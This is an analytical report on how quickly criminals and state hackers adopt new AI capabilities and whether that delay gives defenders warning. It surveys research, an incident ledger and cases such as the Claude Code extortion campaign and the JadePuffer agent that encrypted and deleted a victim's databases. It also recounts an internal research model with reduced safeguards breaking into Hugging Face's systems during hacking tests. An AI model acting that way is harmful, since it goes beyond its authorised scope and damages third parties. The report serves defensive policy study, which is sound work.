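# How long criminals and state hackers take to use new AI capabilities, and whether the delay gives warning time

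## What is attacker uptake lag, and why might it count as warning time?

Attacker uptake lag is the time between when a new AI capability appears and when criminals or state hackers first use it against real targets. It matters because language models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and keep up a convincing conversation with a scam victim. Developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, usually before a model's launch, to test whether it can give serious help with harm such as hacking.

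A worrying test result gives defenders some notice, and the obvious measure of it is the number of days until launch, which can be small. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, the company's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave selected outside organisations access that month.

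But after a model launches, somebody who wants to misuse it still has to get hold of it, get round its safeguards and fit it into a way of stealing money or secrets that probably works well enough already. If that takes half a year, defenders have half a year on top of the six weeks, and they can do much more in that time.

### From test result to attack

Seven events matter here. The table gives them in one plausible order, with dates from an invented case.

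| Event | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Evaluation finding | 1 March: testers find that Model A can break into a weakly defended company network |
| Launch | 1 April: Model A opens to paying customers. 1 September: a rival releases Model B, which has the same ability, as a free download |
| First attacker use | 1 November: a ransomware gang uses Model B against a real company |
| Detection | 1 December: a security firm works out that the gang used AI |
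| Public disclosure | 1 February: the firm publishes its report |
| Defence in place | 1 June: most companies of that kind have closed the holes |
| Mass use | 1 September: dozens of gangs use Model B as a matter of routine |

The evaluation-to-launch gap runs from the finding to the release, and is one month for Model A. The first-use lag runs from a release to the first real attack that uses the model. It is two months for Model B, but Model A has no first-use lag because no attacker used it. The mass-use lag runs from a release to routine use by many attackers, and is a year for Model B. The capability lag runs from the day any model first showed the ability to the day attackers used that ability, whichever model they used. In this example it is eight months.

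A researcher who followed only Model A would conclude that attackers had ignored the new ability, while one who followed only Model B would conclude that they had adopted it quickly. Defenders have to worry about the ability whichever model provides it, so the capability lag is the most relevant measure for them. Its weakness is that the starting date depends on somebody having noticed the ability.

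Only operational use, meaning use against a real target, counts as an attack here. Forum boasts, adverts for criminal chatbots and private experiments don't count. The three months between the gang's break-in and the security firm's report are the reporting delay, which makes every estimate of the other lags less certain. Usable warning time runs from when defenders start acting on a signal to when attackers reach a given level of harm, so defenders who start late may have none left, even if the lag is long.

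Real cases don't always follow the table's order. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights (the model's parameters) by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) only after the model was in public use. They found it well below the best models at hacking. If they had found it among the best, defenders would have had at most eleven days before anyone could download it.

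### Who the attackers are, and how a release reaches them

Profit-seeking hackers break into computers to extort, steal or sell access. Fraudsters target people, and want fluent text, cloned voices and fake faces more than code. State groups spy and sabotage; they have salaries and time, and mostly don't have to turn a profit. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, breaks the question down by the hacker's profile and the phase of the attack. This is useful because a model that writes excellent phishing emails does little for someone who needs to find a new flaw in a router.

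Skill probably separates these attackers as much as motive does. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects only highly capable actors to get the full value of frontier AI in advanced operations in the near term, while a wider group repurposes commercial and open models. The paper also predicts that many small criminals will get ready-made AI from services that generate phishing kits or adapt public exploits. If that's right, the mass-use lag depends less on how long thousands of criminals take to learn to use a model than on how long one competent seller takes to build a service with it.

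A new capability can reach attackers by several routes. With a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. The developer can also restrict access to selected users. Under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview, Anthropic extended access to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's supervision, so nobody can recall it.

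The remaining route is a new agent framework, which requires no new model. An agent framework is software that lets language models use tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. Anyone can use an open-source framework, such as CAI from the company Alias Robotics, with whatever model they already have. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes CAI agents compromising consumer products. It also describes the same family of tools defending networks, and reports that in controlled contests the defending agents patched vulnerabilities faster than the attackers could exploit them. A better framework can immediately make every model already in circulation more capable, which makes a capability's release date hard to define.

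The date a model becomes available is hard to pin down for ordinary models too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's after eleven days. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Even after the weights are public, a gang may lack the hardware to use them, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Conversely, well-resourced attackers can get around restrictions by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign equivalent. Commey distinguishes these sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, who mostly use what is cheap and public, and the distinction will matter for almost every date in the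 record.

### The idea of an adaptation buffer

The argument that society can use the time before a capability spreads is older than the phrase "adaptation buffer". *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) took much of its reasoning from a 2020 paper on data efficiency by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. The 2023 paper starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training has an access effect (more people can reach a given level of performance) and a performance effect (the same money buys a better model). Together, these effects mean that the biggest spenders usually encounter a dangerous capability first and everyone else gets it later.

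Pilz and colleagues called the time in between a "critical period", in which governments could regulate or build defences. In most of their paper, the period starts when a developer discovers the ability, but in the conclusion it starts when the developer discloses it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also uses disclosure as the start, and specifies disclosure to governments. Discovery and disclosure can be months apart, and a company that delays disclosure leaves hospitals and software vendors less time to prepare. The period ends when malicious actors have the ability, even if they haven't yet used it in an attack.

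*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain more finely, into five steps. For example, a company builds a new model (development), a criminal gains access to it (diffusion), he uses it to write phishing emails to another firm's staff (use), the emails get him into the firm's files (initial harm), and he sells what he finds to a foreign state (impact). Restrictions on models act on development and diffusion. Adaptation, which the paper defines as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion, acts on the last three steps. The firm can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train them and limit who may open sensitive files (defence), or seed its servers with false documents so that a theft does less damage (remedy).

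Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation because restrictions on AI weaken as more developers can build the same thing, and because restricted models can leak. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request, and it was online within a week. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time, but don't name a particular window. They point to American research agencies that paid to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. They treat diffusion and use as separate steps, so an uptake lag could fall between them, but they don't estimate how long it lasts. They also acknowledge that societies adapt slowly, as with measures against smoking, which took decades after people widely understood the harm.

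The phrase comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner thinks that can't work for a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because the cost of reproducing it keeps dropping. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Enforcement would have to reach a growing number of people while catching fewer of them.

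Toner proposes instead treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as a limited period in which everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders would use it to rework the security of critical infrastructure, put frontier models' skills into defensive software and plan for recovery. She gives two ways to lengthen the period. Developers can delay open releases so that it ends later, and researchers can forecast specific abilities earlier so that it starts sooner. This buffer can therefore start before any model has the ability, and it ends when the ability is widely available, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

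Governments and companies now estimate similar delays. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the gap between open and closed models a "preparation time". In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models did about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model whose weights came out in November did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June, and judged that the gap had broadly held. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it forecast that many other companies would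 have Mythos-class models in six to twelve months.

These figures all compare models with each other and don't measure what attackers do. As Commey insists, the lag between release dates, the time a given actor needs to get a good-enough substitute, and the time to a deployed attack or defence are different quantities, and only the first has been measured decently. The uptake lag can be added to the release lag if an attacker waits for the open-weight model, in which case five months until open weights plus five months of criminal delay makes ten. But an attacker who gets into the closed model through a stolen or fraudulent account can start before the open weights are released.

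### The case that the warning comes too late

A lag gives warning only if someone notices when it begins. Attackers have good reason to keep quiet, and in the invented case above, the gang knew what it could do three months before the public did. A more ambitious group could have carried out a serious attack in that time. On this view, the first serious attack may also be the first sign that uptake has started, and the lag becomes known only afterwards, through investigators' reports.

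A long typical lag doesn't give much warning of the most serious attacks. If most criminals take a year to start using a new model but one state group takes a week, the average lag is long, but that group could still launch a serious attack in the first month. The attackers the National Cyber Security Centre expects to use frontier AI well first are roughly those most able to do grave damage.

Defenders can also miss the start of the buffer, or get no buffer at all. Pilz and colleagues concede that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may become apparent only once a model is broadly available, including to malicious users. Toner describes a worse case, in which someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The ability would then appear everywhere at once, with no period when only frontier models had it. A rise in observed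 attacks is a poor alarm because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, it could come from AI assistance or simply from better detection.

Whether the delay gives useful warning also depends on how quickly defenders can act. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites British government figures from 2023 showing that a working exploit usually reaches criminal forums less than a week after certain critical patches come out, while a tenth of devices may still lack the patch four months later. By October 2025 the time available to fix a disclosed flaw had shrunk to days in some cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects AI to shorten it further by turning descriptions of flaws into working attacks for people who couldn't have written them, and *Asymmetry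 by Design* (2025) adds that defenders often adopt new AI tools later than attackers do. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while capabilities would advance substantially within months. Uren (2026) wrote in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already closed the gap. AISI's tests the next month don't support that claim, but even a four-month gap would give a hospital little time to prepare.

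An incident from July 2026 suggests that a capability can also harm a real victim before launch, during its evaluation-to-launch gap. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. Commey recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it was running in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. This isn't a case of uptake, because no attacker had adopted the capability.

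All this is a strong argument against waiting for reported attacks before responding. It is a weaker argument against acting on evaluation results, because defenders who do that don't need to see criminals use a capability first. They do need to finish in time. Commey's condition for a defender-first release is that protection must be working before attackers get a substitute by any route and before the model goes public. Meeting only one of those deadlines gives defenders no exclusive head start. Some defenders appear to be trying. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But customers still have to install the patches that vendors ship.

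## How can the lag be measured from published reports?

A report that attackers have used AI usually has one reliable date, its publication date. The time from the model's release to that date is the reported lag, which is the sum of three delays: release to use, use to detection, and detection to publication. The first is the first-use lag. The other two make up the reporting delay, which depends more on investigators and their employers than on attackers.

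The first-use lag can't be longer than the reported lag, but it can be much shorter. If a company reveals fourteen months after launching a chatbot that a gang has been using it, the gang may have started in the thirteenth month or in the first week. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because they know only that the event happened before a certain date. An undetected attacker may also have started before the one in the report.

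Published reports can appear long after somebody writes a hacking tool. The Hacker News (2025) covered MalTerminal, a program that gets GPT-4 to write ransomware code while it runs, in September 2025, thirty months after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. But the program relies on an OpenAI web address that the company deprecated in early November 2023, which suggests that somebody wrote it within eight months of GPT-4's launch. If so, at least 22 months passed before the news coverage. This still doesn't give a date of first use, because nobody has found evidence of an attack with MalTerminal. A security tester may have written it as a demonstration.

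Having no reports of a model's misuse is harder to interpret than having a late one, because either attackers haven't misused the model or investigators haven't caught them. Deciding which is more likely requires an estimate of how often investigators catch such misuse.

Measured lags for recent models tend to be too short, because slower cases haven't had time to appear. In December 2026, a model released in October can have a reported lag of two months at most. Suppose reported lags are always spread evenly between two and twelve months. A researcher looking back from December 2026 would have every case for models released in early 2025, with an average lag of seven months. For models released in August 2026, she would have only the cases reported within four months, with an average lag of three. Attackers would seem to be speeding up sharply even though the lags hadn't changed. She could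 avoid this error by giving every model the same follow-up period, for example by counting how many models had a reported case within four months of release.

### When the AI attack wasn't one

True reports can make the lag look too long, and in August 2025 a false one nearly made it look too short. On 27 August, the security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released on 5 August, so anyone tracking criminal uptake could have recorded a lag of 22 days.

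But NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built PromptLock to demonstrate that language models could carry out a complete attack. ESET had thought from the start that PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished work, and had not seen it in any attack. In a note of 3 September, ESET acknowledged the academic prototype and maintained that the samples were the first known AI-powered ransomware. That may be right, but the 22 days don't measure how long criminals took to use a new AI capability.

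Attackers can also make malware look as if it uses AI when it doesn't. Researchers at Akamai, an internet security company, were hunting for malware that uses language models when they found a program contacting a web address with the same ending as a chatbot service's. They expected it to fetch AI-written code, but its requests lacked the headers that such a service requires, and the address was a channel for controlling the malware. A search that checked only addresses would have wrongly counted the program as malware that uses AI.

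Mistakes like these distort a first-use date more than a count. One false case among three hundred barely changes the total, but the first-use date depends entirely on the earliest case, so an error there can shift the date by months.

### What investigators can and can't observe

Published reports draw on several kinds of evidence, and each has its own blind spots.

| Evidence | What it can date | What it tends to miss |
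|---|---|---|
| Provider account records | The attacker's prompts | Rivals' models, and accounts that look innocent |
| Incident response | The break-in, sometimes to the minute | AI used in preparation, and often the model |
| Recovered malware | The writing or uploading of a file | Whether anyone attacked with it |
| Forum posts | The start of talk and sales | Private groups, most state hackers, and whether an attack followed |
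| Victim complaints | The fraud or the loss | Whether AI made the voice, face or text |

Provider records are the best of these for dating first use, since an AI company can often look up when an account started asking for help with hacking. Companies seldom publish that date. Anthropic published a single analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so the oldest bans were about a year old by the time it came out. A provider also sees only its own customers. When Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed misuse by state hackers in February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that all the cases they had detected involved their own models. The two companies could not have seen the same hackers using other companies' models, so this doesn't show that the hackers preferred theirs.

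Incident responders work from evidence on the victim's network, so they can date an attack precisely and sometimes identify the tool. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI. The intruder got into subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. Identifying the tool doesn't necessarily identify the model behind it, because one tool can often work with several models. If an attacker used a chatbot only to choose a target or polish an email, the victim's servers may hold no sign of it.

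Attackers sometimes carelessly leave their own infrastructure exposed, which can reveal far more than a victim's logs. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case in which affiliates (freelancers who break in and deploy a gang's ransomware) ran AI workflows with a human approving the steps. They had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Such finds depend on luck, and the most careful groups are probably the least likely to make this mistake.

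Old malware discovered years later can show that attackers used a capability earlier than previously known. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a year-long search of VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Researchers looked for prompts written into the code and for the keys that let software use a commercial model, and found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most software with such a key is harmless, so they also used a language model to judge whether the prompts they found showed malicious intent. The search found the malware MalTerminal. The method can't find ordinary malware that a chatbot helped to write, because such malware need not contain a key or a prompt.

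Forum posts show when people discussed AI, and the date depends heavily on which posts the researcher picks. In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a fraud forum, AI terms appear before ChatGPT's release in some kinds of post and 18 or 27 months after it in others. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) tracks monthly threads on cybercrime forums. Neither measure counts attacks. Victims know that something happened to them and roughly when, but they may not know whether AI was used. Someone who heard a relative's voice on the phone may have no recording, and can't easily tell a cloned voice from a good impression.

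The largest gap in published reports is the use of open-weight models on attackers' own computers, where there is no account to ban and no company has a copy of the prompts. PromptLock used an OpenAI model this way, and ESET could study it only because somebody had uploaded samples to VirusTotal. Its use of AI was also relatively easy to identify, because the prompts were inside the program. A criminal who uses the same model to write code and deploys only the code may leave no evidence that AI was involved. As open-weight models improve, a growing share of attackers can do without a hosted service, so published reports could show fewer or later uses of AI even while actual use rises.

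### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

Miessler (2026) says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he built a public ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), to find out how much attackers use AI. It covers attacks since January 2023 in which a published source states that attackers used AI or gives credible grounds to suspect it. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 incidents from 240 sources.

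| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The category "AI did attack work" covers 25 cases in which the AI ran on its own and 67 in which it was semi-autonomous. In the ledger's other 197 cases, the AI assisted a human. These totals change as the ledger grows. When Miessler announced the ledger in a newsletter, it had 286 incidents, and AI did attack work in 78 of the 174 for 2026. He says he has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong.

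Cases in the ledger fall into three grades, based on the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. In the 146 confirmed cases, the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as account data, recovered prompts or a recording. In the 110 strong cases, a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. In the 33 suspected cases, the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast.

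A case can have a high grade even if its date, or how much the AI helped, is uncertain. But the minimum grade a researcher accepts affects the first date in the record. The earliest suspected case is a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice in April 2023, the earliest strong one is a face-swap fraud in May, and the earliest confirmed one is from August. A researcher who accepts only confirmed cases therefore starts four months later than one who also accepts suspected ones, and this difference comes from the standard of evidence rather than from anything the attackers did.

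The ledger is also limited as a measure of lags because it names a model in only 119 of the 289 cases, leaving 170 with no particular release to measure from. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers; 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. In most cases, then, no outsider has checked the work, and PromptLock shows why such checks matter. Still, a single publisher isn't always a bad sign, because often nobody outside the AI company can see the prompts.

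Each yearly total of published cases is the number of AI-assisted attacks multiplied by the share that somebody recognises and writes up, so it can rise even if criminal uptake doesn't. Suppose that attackers had carried out 1,000 such attacks in each year from 2024 to 2026, and that the share reaching publication had risen from 2.7% to 8% to 17.7%. The ledger would have the same totals as it has now. The true share very likely has risen, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers increasingly report attackers using their models, and firms such as SentinelOne have developed new ways to search for them. Late reporting, however, lowers the 2026 total, because some of that year's attacks won't come to light until 2027 or later.

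The change in what AI did is better evidence. The share of cases in which AI did attack work rose from none in 2024 to 45% in 2026, and publishing proportionally more cases of every kind would not have changed that share. With only 27 cases in 2024, a true share of up to about a tenth could have produced none by chance, but that is still far below 45%. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because publishers don't pick cases at random. An attack that AI ran by itself makes a better story than a hacker using a chatbot to correct his grammar, and by 2026 publishers may no longer have thought the second kind of case worth reporting. Still, I doubt that changes in what publishers chose to report could account for the whole rise.

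### What 441 days means

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's services, mostly for research, translation and basic coding. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists all five as ChatGPT users under that month. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the reported lag is 441 days.

The 441 days from ChatGPT's launch to the OpenAI and Microsoft reports include reporting delay, so they are only an upper bound on how long state hackers waited. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announces that the company closed the groups' accounts, but does not say when the groups began or when anyone noticed. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes one Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, as interacting with language models "throughout 2023". Taken literally, this means that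 the group had started by the end of January 2023, at most 62 days after ChatGPT's launch, and that at least 379 of the 441 days were reporting delay. On the loosest reading, it had started by the end of December, at most 396 days after the launch. Neither company gives a start date that would tighten the bound for the other four groups.

The ledger's five entries for 2023 all involve cloned voices or faked faces. None involves a hacker using a chatbot, although at least one state group was using language models that year. The yearly record counts that group's use under 2024, when it became public. When the victim knows the day of the attack, the ledger can use the true date, so the monthly record probably mixes attack dates with disclosure dates.

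Microsoft's method of finding the five groups could also have missed earlier users. It was tracking more than 300 attackers, including 160 state groups. It started with activity from infrastructure it already associated with them, then shared what it saw with OpenAI. A group that nobody was tracking could have used ChatGPT from the week it launched without being found. Microsoft also says the five are a sample of what it observed.

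The lag before operational use might have been longer than 441 days, because much of this activity looked exploratory. Microsoft said that its research with OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. Some groups generated text that was probably meant for phishing emails, which would be operational use if they sent it to real targets. If none of them did, 441 days is an upper bound only on the time it took to start experimenting with a chatbot.

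### Where to start the clock

The 441-day figure also depends on counting from ChatGPT's release, and neither company says that the groups used ChatGPT. OpenAI refers only to its services, which also included direct access to its models for software developers. Other starting dates are defensible and give very different lags for the same disclosure.

| Starting point | Date | Days to disclosure |
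|---|---|---|
| Product launch: ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 441 |
| Model version: GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 337 |
| Earlier model with similar abilities: GPT-3, once any developer could sign up | 18 November 2021 | 818 |

A product's launch date is the right starting point for measuring how quickly attackers respond to easy access. ChatGPT gave anyone with a browser a free and convenient way to use a language model, and that may have attracted more hackers than any new ability did. But the model behind a product can change while the name stays the same. ChatGPT in February 2024 could do things that the original could not, so counting from launch can overstate how long attackers took to use an ability by including time before it existed.

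Counting from a model version's release avoids this, provided that somebody knows which version the attacker used. Counting from GPT-4's release would give Salmon Typhoon a negative lag if the group was at work by January 2023, at least six weeks before the model came out. In that case, GPT-4 can't be what drew the group in, though it looks like the natural starting point because OpenAI compared the five groups' activity with earlier tests of it. Those tests had found that GPT-4 gave only limited help with hacking beyond what existing tools offered.

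The third option is to count from the first model with the ability, which gives the capability lag. GPT-3 could already translate and write simple scripts, and counting from it makes the lag look almost twice as long as counting from ChatGPT. But someone has to decide when the ability was good enough, and the tests used to decide can be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a model can score too high because its training data included the test, or too low because the testers failed to draw out what it could do. An inflated score sets the start date too early and makes attackers look slower than they were. If testers underrate a model, the start date may be set by a later one, and attackers who were already using the earlier model will seem to have adopted the ability immediately, or even before it existed.

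Access complicates the capability lag further, because the lag can be counted from a model that only a few companies may use. Commey points out that nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers then take to get a substitute. A capability lag of ten months could therefore mean that attackers got access in the first month and took nine more to use it, or that they waited nine months for access and attacked in the tenth.

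## How soon did cybercriminals use generative AI to hack?

Criminals were sharing code written with OpenAI's tools three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It took about sixteen months for a security firm to report real attacks using malware that a chatbot had probably helped write. Criminals seem to have been quicker with coding agents, which can run commands and edit files by themselves. An extortionist was using Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, against real organisations about five months after its first release.

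| What criminals did | Release of the AI | Use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted scripts made with OpenAI's help | ChatGPT: 30 November 2022 | 21 December 2022 (forum post) | 6 January 2023 |
| Sold chatbots for crime | GPT-J, behind one of them: June 2021 | Early to mid-2023 (sales) | July 2023 |
| Spread malware with apparently AI-written code | Model unknown | By April 2024 | April 2024 |
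| Extorted at least 17 organisations | Claude Code: February 2025 | July 2025 | 27 August 2025 |
| Prepared an exploit for an undisclosed flaw | Model unknown | Unknown; Google may have prevented it | 11 May 2026 |
| Destroyed a victim's databases (JadePuffer) | Models unknown | Late June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |

The Claude Code case is the only row with a known product, an approximate date of use and real victims, so no other row gives a proper first-use lag.

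### From forum posts to working malware

Check Point, an Israeli security firm, reported the earliest forum experiments in January 2023. One user had posted an encryption script, which he said was his first, and credited OpenAI with helping him finish it. Check Point thought somebody could turn the script into ransomware with modest changes, but did not connect it to an attack. The three weeks therefore measure how long a criminal took to try the technology and show it off.

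Sellers soon followed with chatbots marketed to criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the study of cybercrime forums, quotes an advert from the first quarter of 2023 for one that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff", and by July the press was covering WormGPT and FraudGPT. The study found very little discussion of whether such products worked. Most posts were requests for free access, speculation, or complaints that the code was useless without an expert to fix it. A separate team that tested a range of these services in 2023 did get malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites out of them. But when one widely reported chatbot left the market, people who said they had built it admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

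The same people said their product ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in June 2021. Anyone could have built such a chatbot two years earlier, but the sellers appeared only after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous. In this case, publicity probably mattered more than any new ability, and a forecaster counting from GPT-J's release would have waited about two years for such a product.

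Evidence that criminals were using AI-written code in attacks emerged in 2024. In April, the security firm Proofpoint reported that a known criminal group had sent German organisations password-stealing malware with a script that a language model had probably written. In September, HP described a similar campaign against French speakers, which its researchers had seen in June. In both cases, investigators inferred AI use from unusually thorough comments explaining the code, which chatbots usually add and malware authors seldom write. Criminals could have removed such comments from earlier attacks, so sixteen months is only an upper bound on how long they took to attack with chatbot-written code.

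### A coding agent and a new flaw

The extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 was different because the AI helped carry out the break-ins. One criminal used Claude Code to find ways into networks, choose which data to take and steal it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files rather than encrypting them, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. A human directed the campaign, but the agent did work that would normally have taken a team.

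Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025 and Anthropic disrupted the campaign in July, so the first-use lag was at most five months or a little more. It was probably shorter, because the criminal must have started before Anthropic caught him. Counting from the agent's general release in May gives about two months. Either figure is far below the sixteen months for chatbot-written malware, but the comparison overstates the evidence that criminals sped up, because Anthropic could read this criminal's prompts, whereas Proofpoint and HP had to recognise a chatbot's style in code they happened to catch.

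In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to the report, several prominent criminals had planned together to use an exploit for the flaw in a mass attack. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor login on a popular tool for administering computers. Google's researchers told the vendor, and they think they may have stopped the attack before it began.

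They have "high confidence" that AI helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit. Their evidence is stronger for the writing, because the script had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. For the discovery, they also cite the type of flaw, a mistaken exception that the developer had written into the login rules. Language models are better at spotting such contradictions than the usual scanning tools. Their argument is plausible, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot only to write the script.

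Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and doesn't name another, so the first-use lag can't be calculated from this case. The case also may not count as operational use, because the planned attack may never have happened. It does show that by May 2026 at least one criminal group had a working exploit of a kind that criminals usually have to buy or wait for.

### JadePuffer

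Seven weeks later, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what Clark's company, the security firm Sysdig, considers the first documented ransomware operation driven from start to finish by a language model. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the attacker. An AI agent broke into an internet-facing server, collected passwords and keys, and used the server to attack a second one that held the victim's production databases. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the second server, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code during the operation.

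Clark's best evidence that no human was typing is how quickly the agent recovered from errors. After one failed login, it diagnosed the problem and sent a corrected 15-line program 31 seconds later. An ordinary script can't diagnose an error that its author didn't foresee. The code also contained many comments explaining why each step was worth taking, including which databases would bring the highest return.

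CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* dates the attack to late June 2026, only days before it was disclosed. But Clark says one telling behaviour recurred in sessions weeks apart, so the attacker had probably been using the agent since early June or before. Investigators also found signs of several models but didn't establish which ones were used in the attack, so the delay between a model's release and its criminal use can't be calculated.

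However, Clark told CyberScoop that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent also logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that it hadn't found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, considered the operator directing the model distinctly unskilled.

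The ransom demand supports Walton. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the attacker couldn't have restored the data even if the victim had paid. The Bitcoin address in the note is a well-known example from programmers' documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. But it is a live wallet, so Clark couldn't rule out that the attacker controlled it.

Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware. Somebody without much skill did use an agent to wreck a company's databases, but it's less clear that such a person could make a business of it, because that depends on victims believing they will get their data back. The agent also relied on old weaknesses, including a login flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020, so a better-maintained server might have stopped it.

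Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported on 20 July that the attacker had run a follow-up campaign using a program built to destroy AI model files. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes two other cases that came to light at about the same time. In one, a lone hacker used AI to carry out a cloud attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. In the other, a bank fraud scheme in Mexico relied partly on AI-generated malware.

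### What criminals tell each other

If many criminals were hacking successfully with AI, some would probably boast about it or try to sell the method. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, looked for such talk between January and July 2025. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, whose search tool returned 12,707 threads on malicious uses of AI. They excluded threads about AI pornography or dubious cryptocurrency trading bots, and threads that only listed free tools. Their final sample was 163 conversations from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors. Some of the forums were open to beginners, and others admitted only vetted members.

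Dupont and colleagues then coded the conversations by hand, using a theory of how innovations spread. In this theory, people hear about an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, start using it, and then keep or abandon it. They concluded that cybercriminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators and a much larger audience that hadn't made up its mind.

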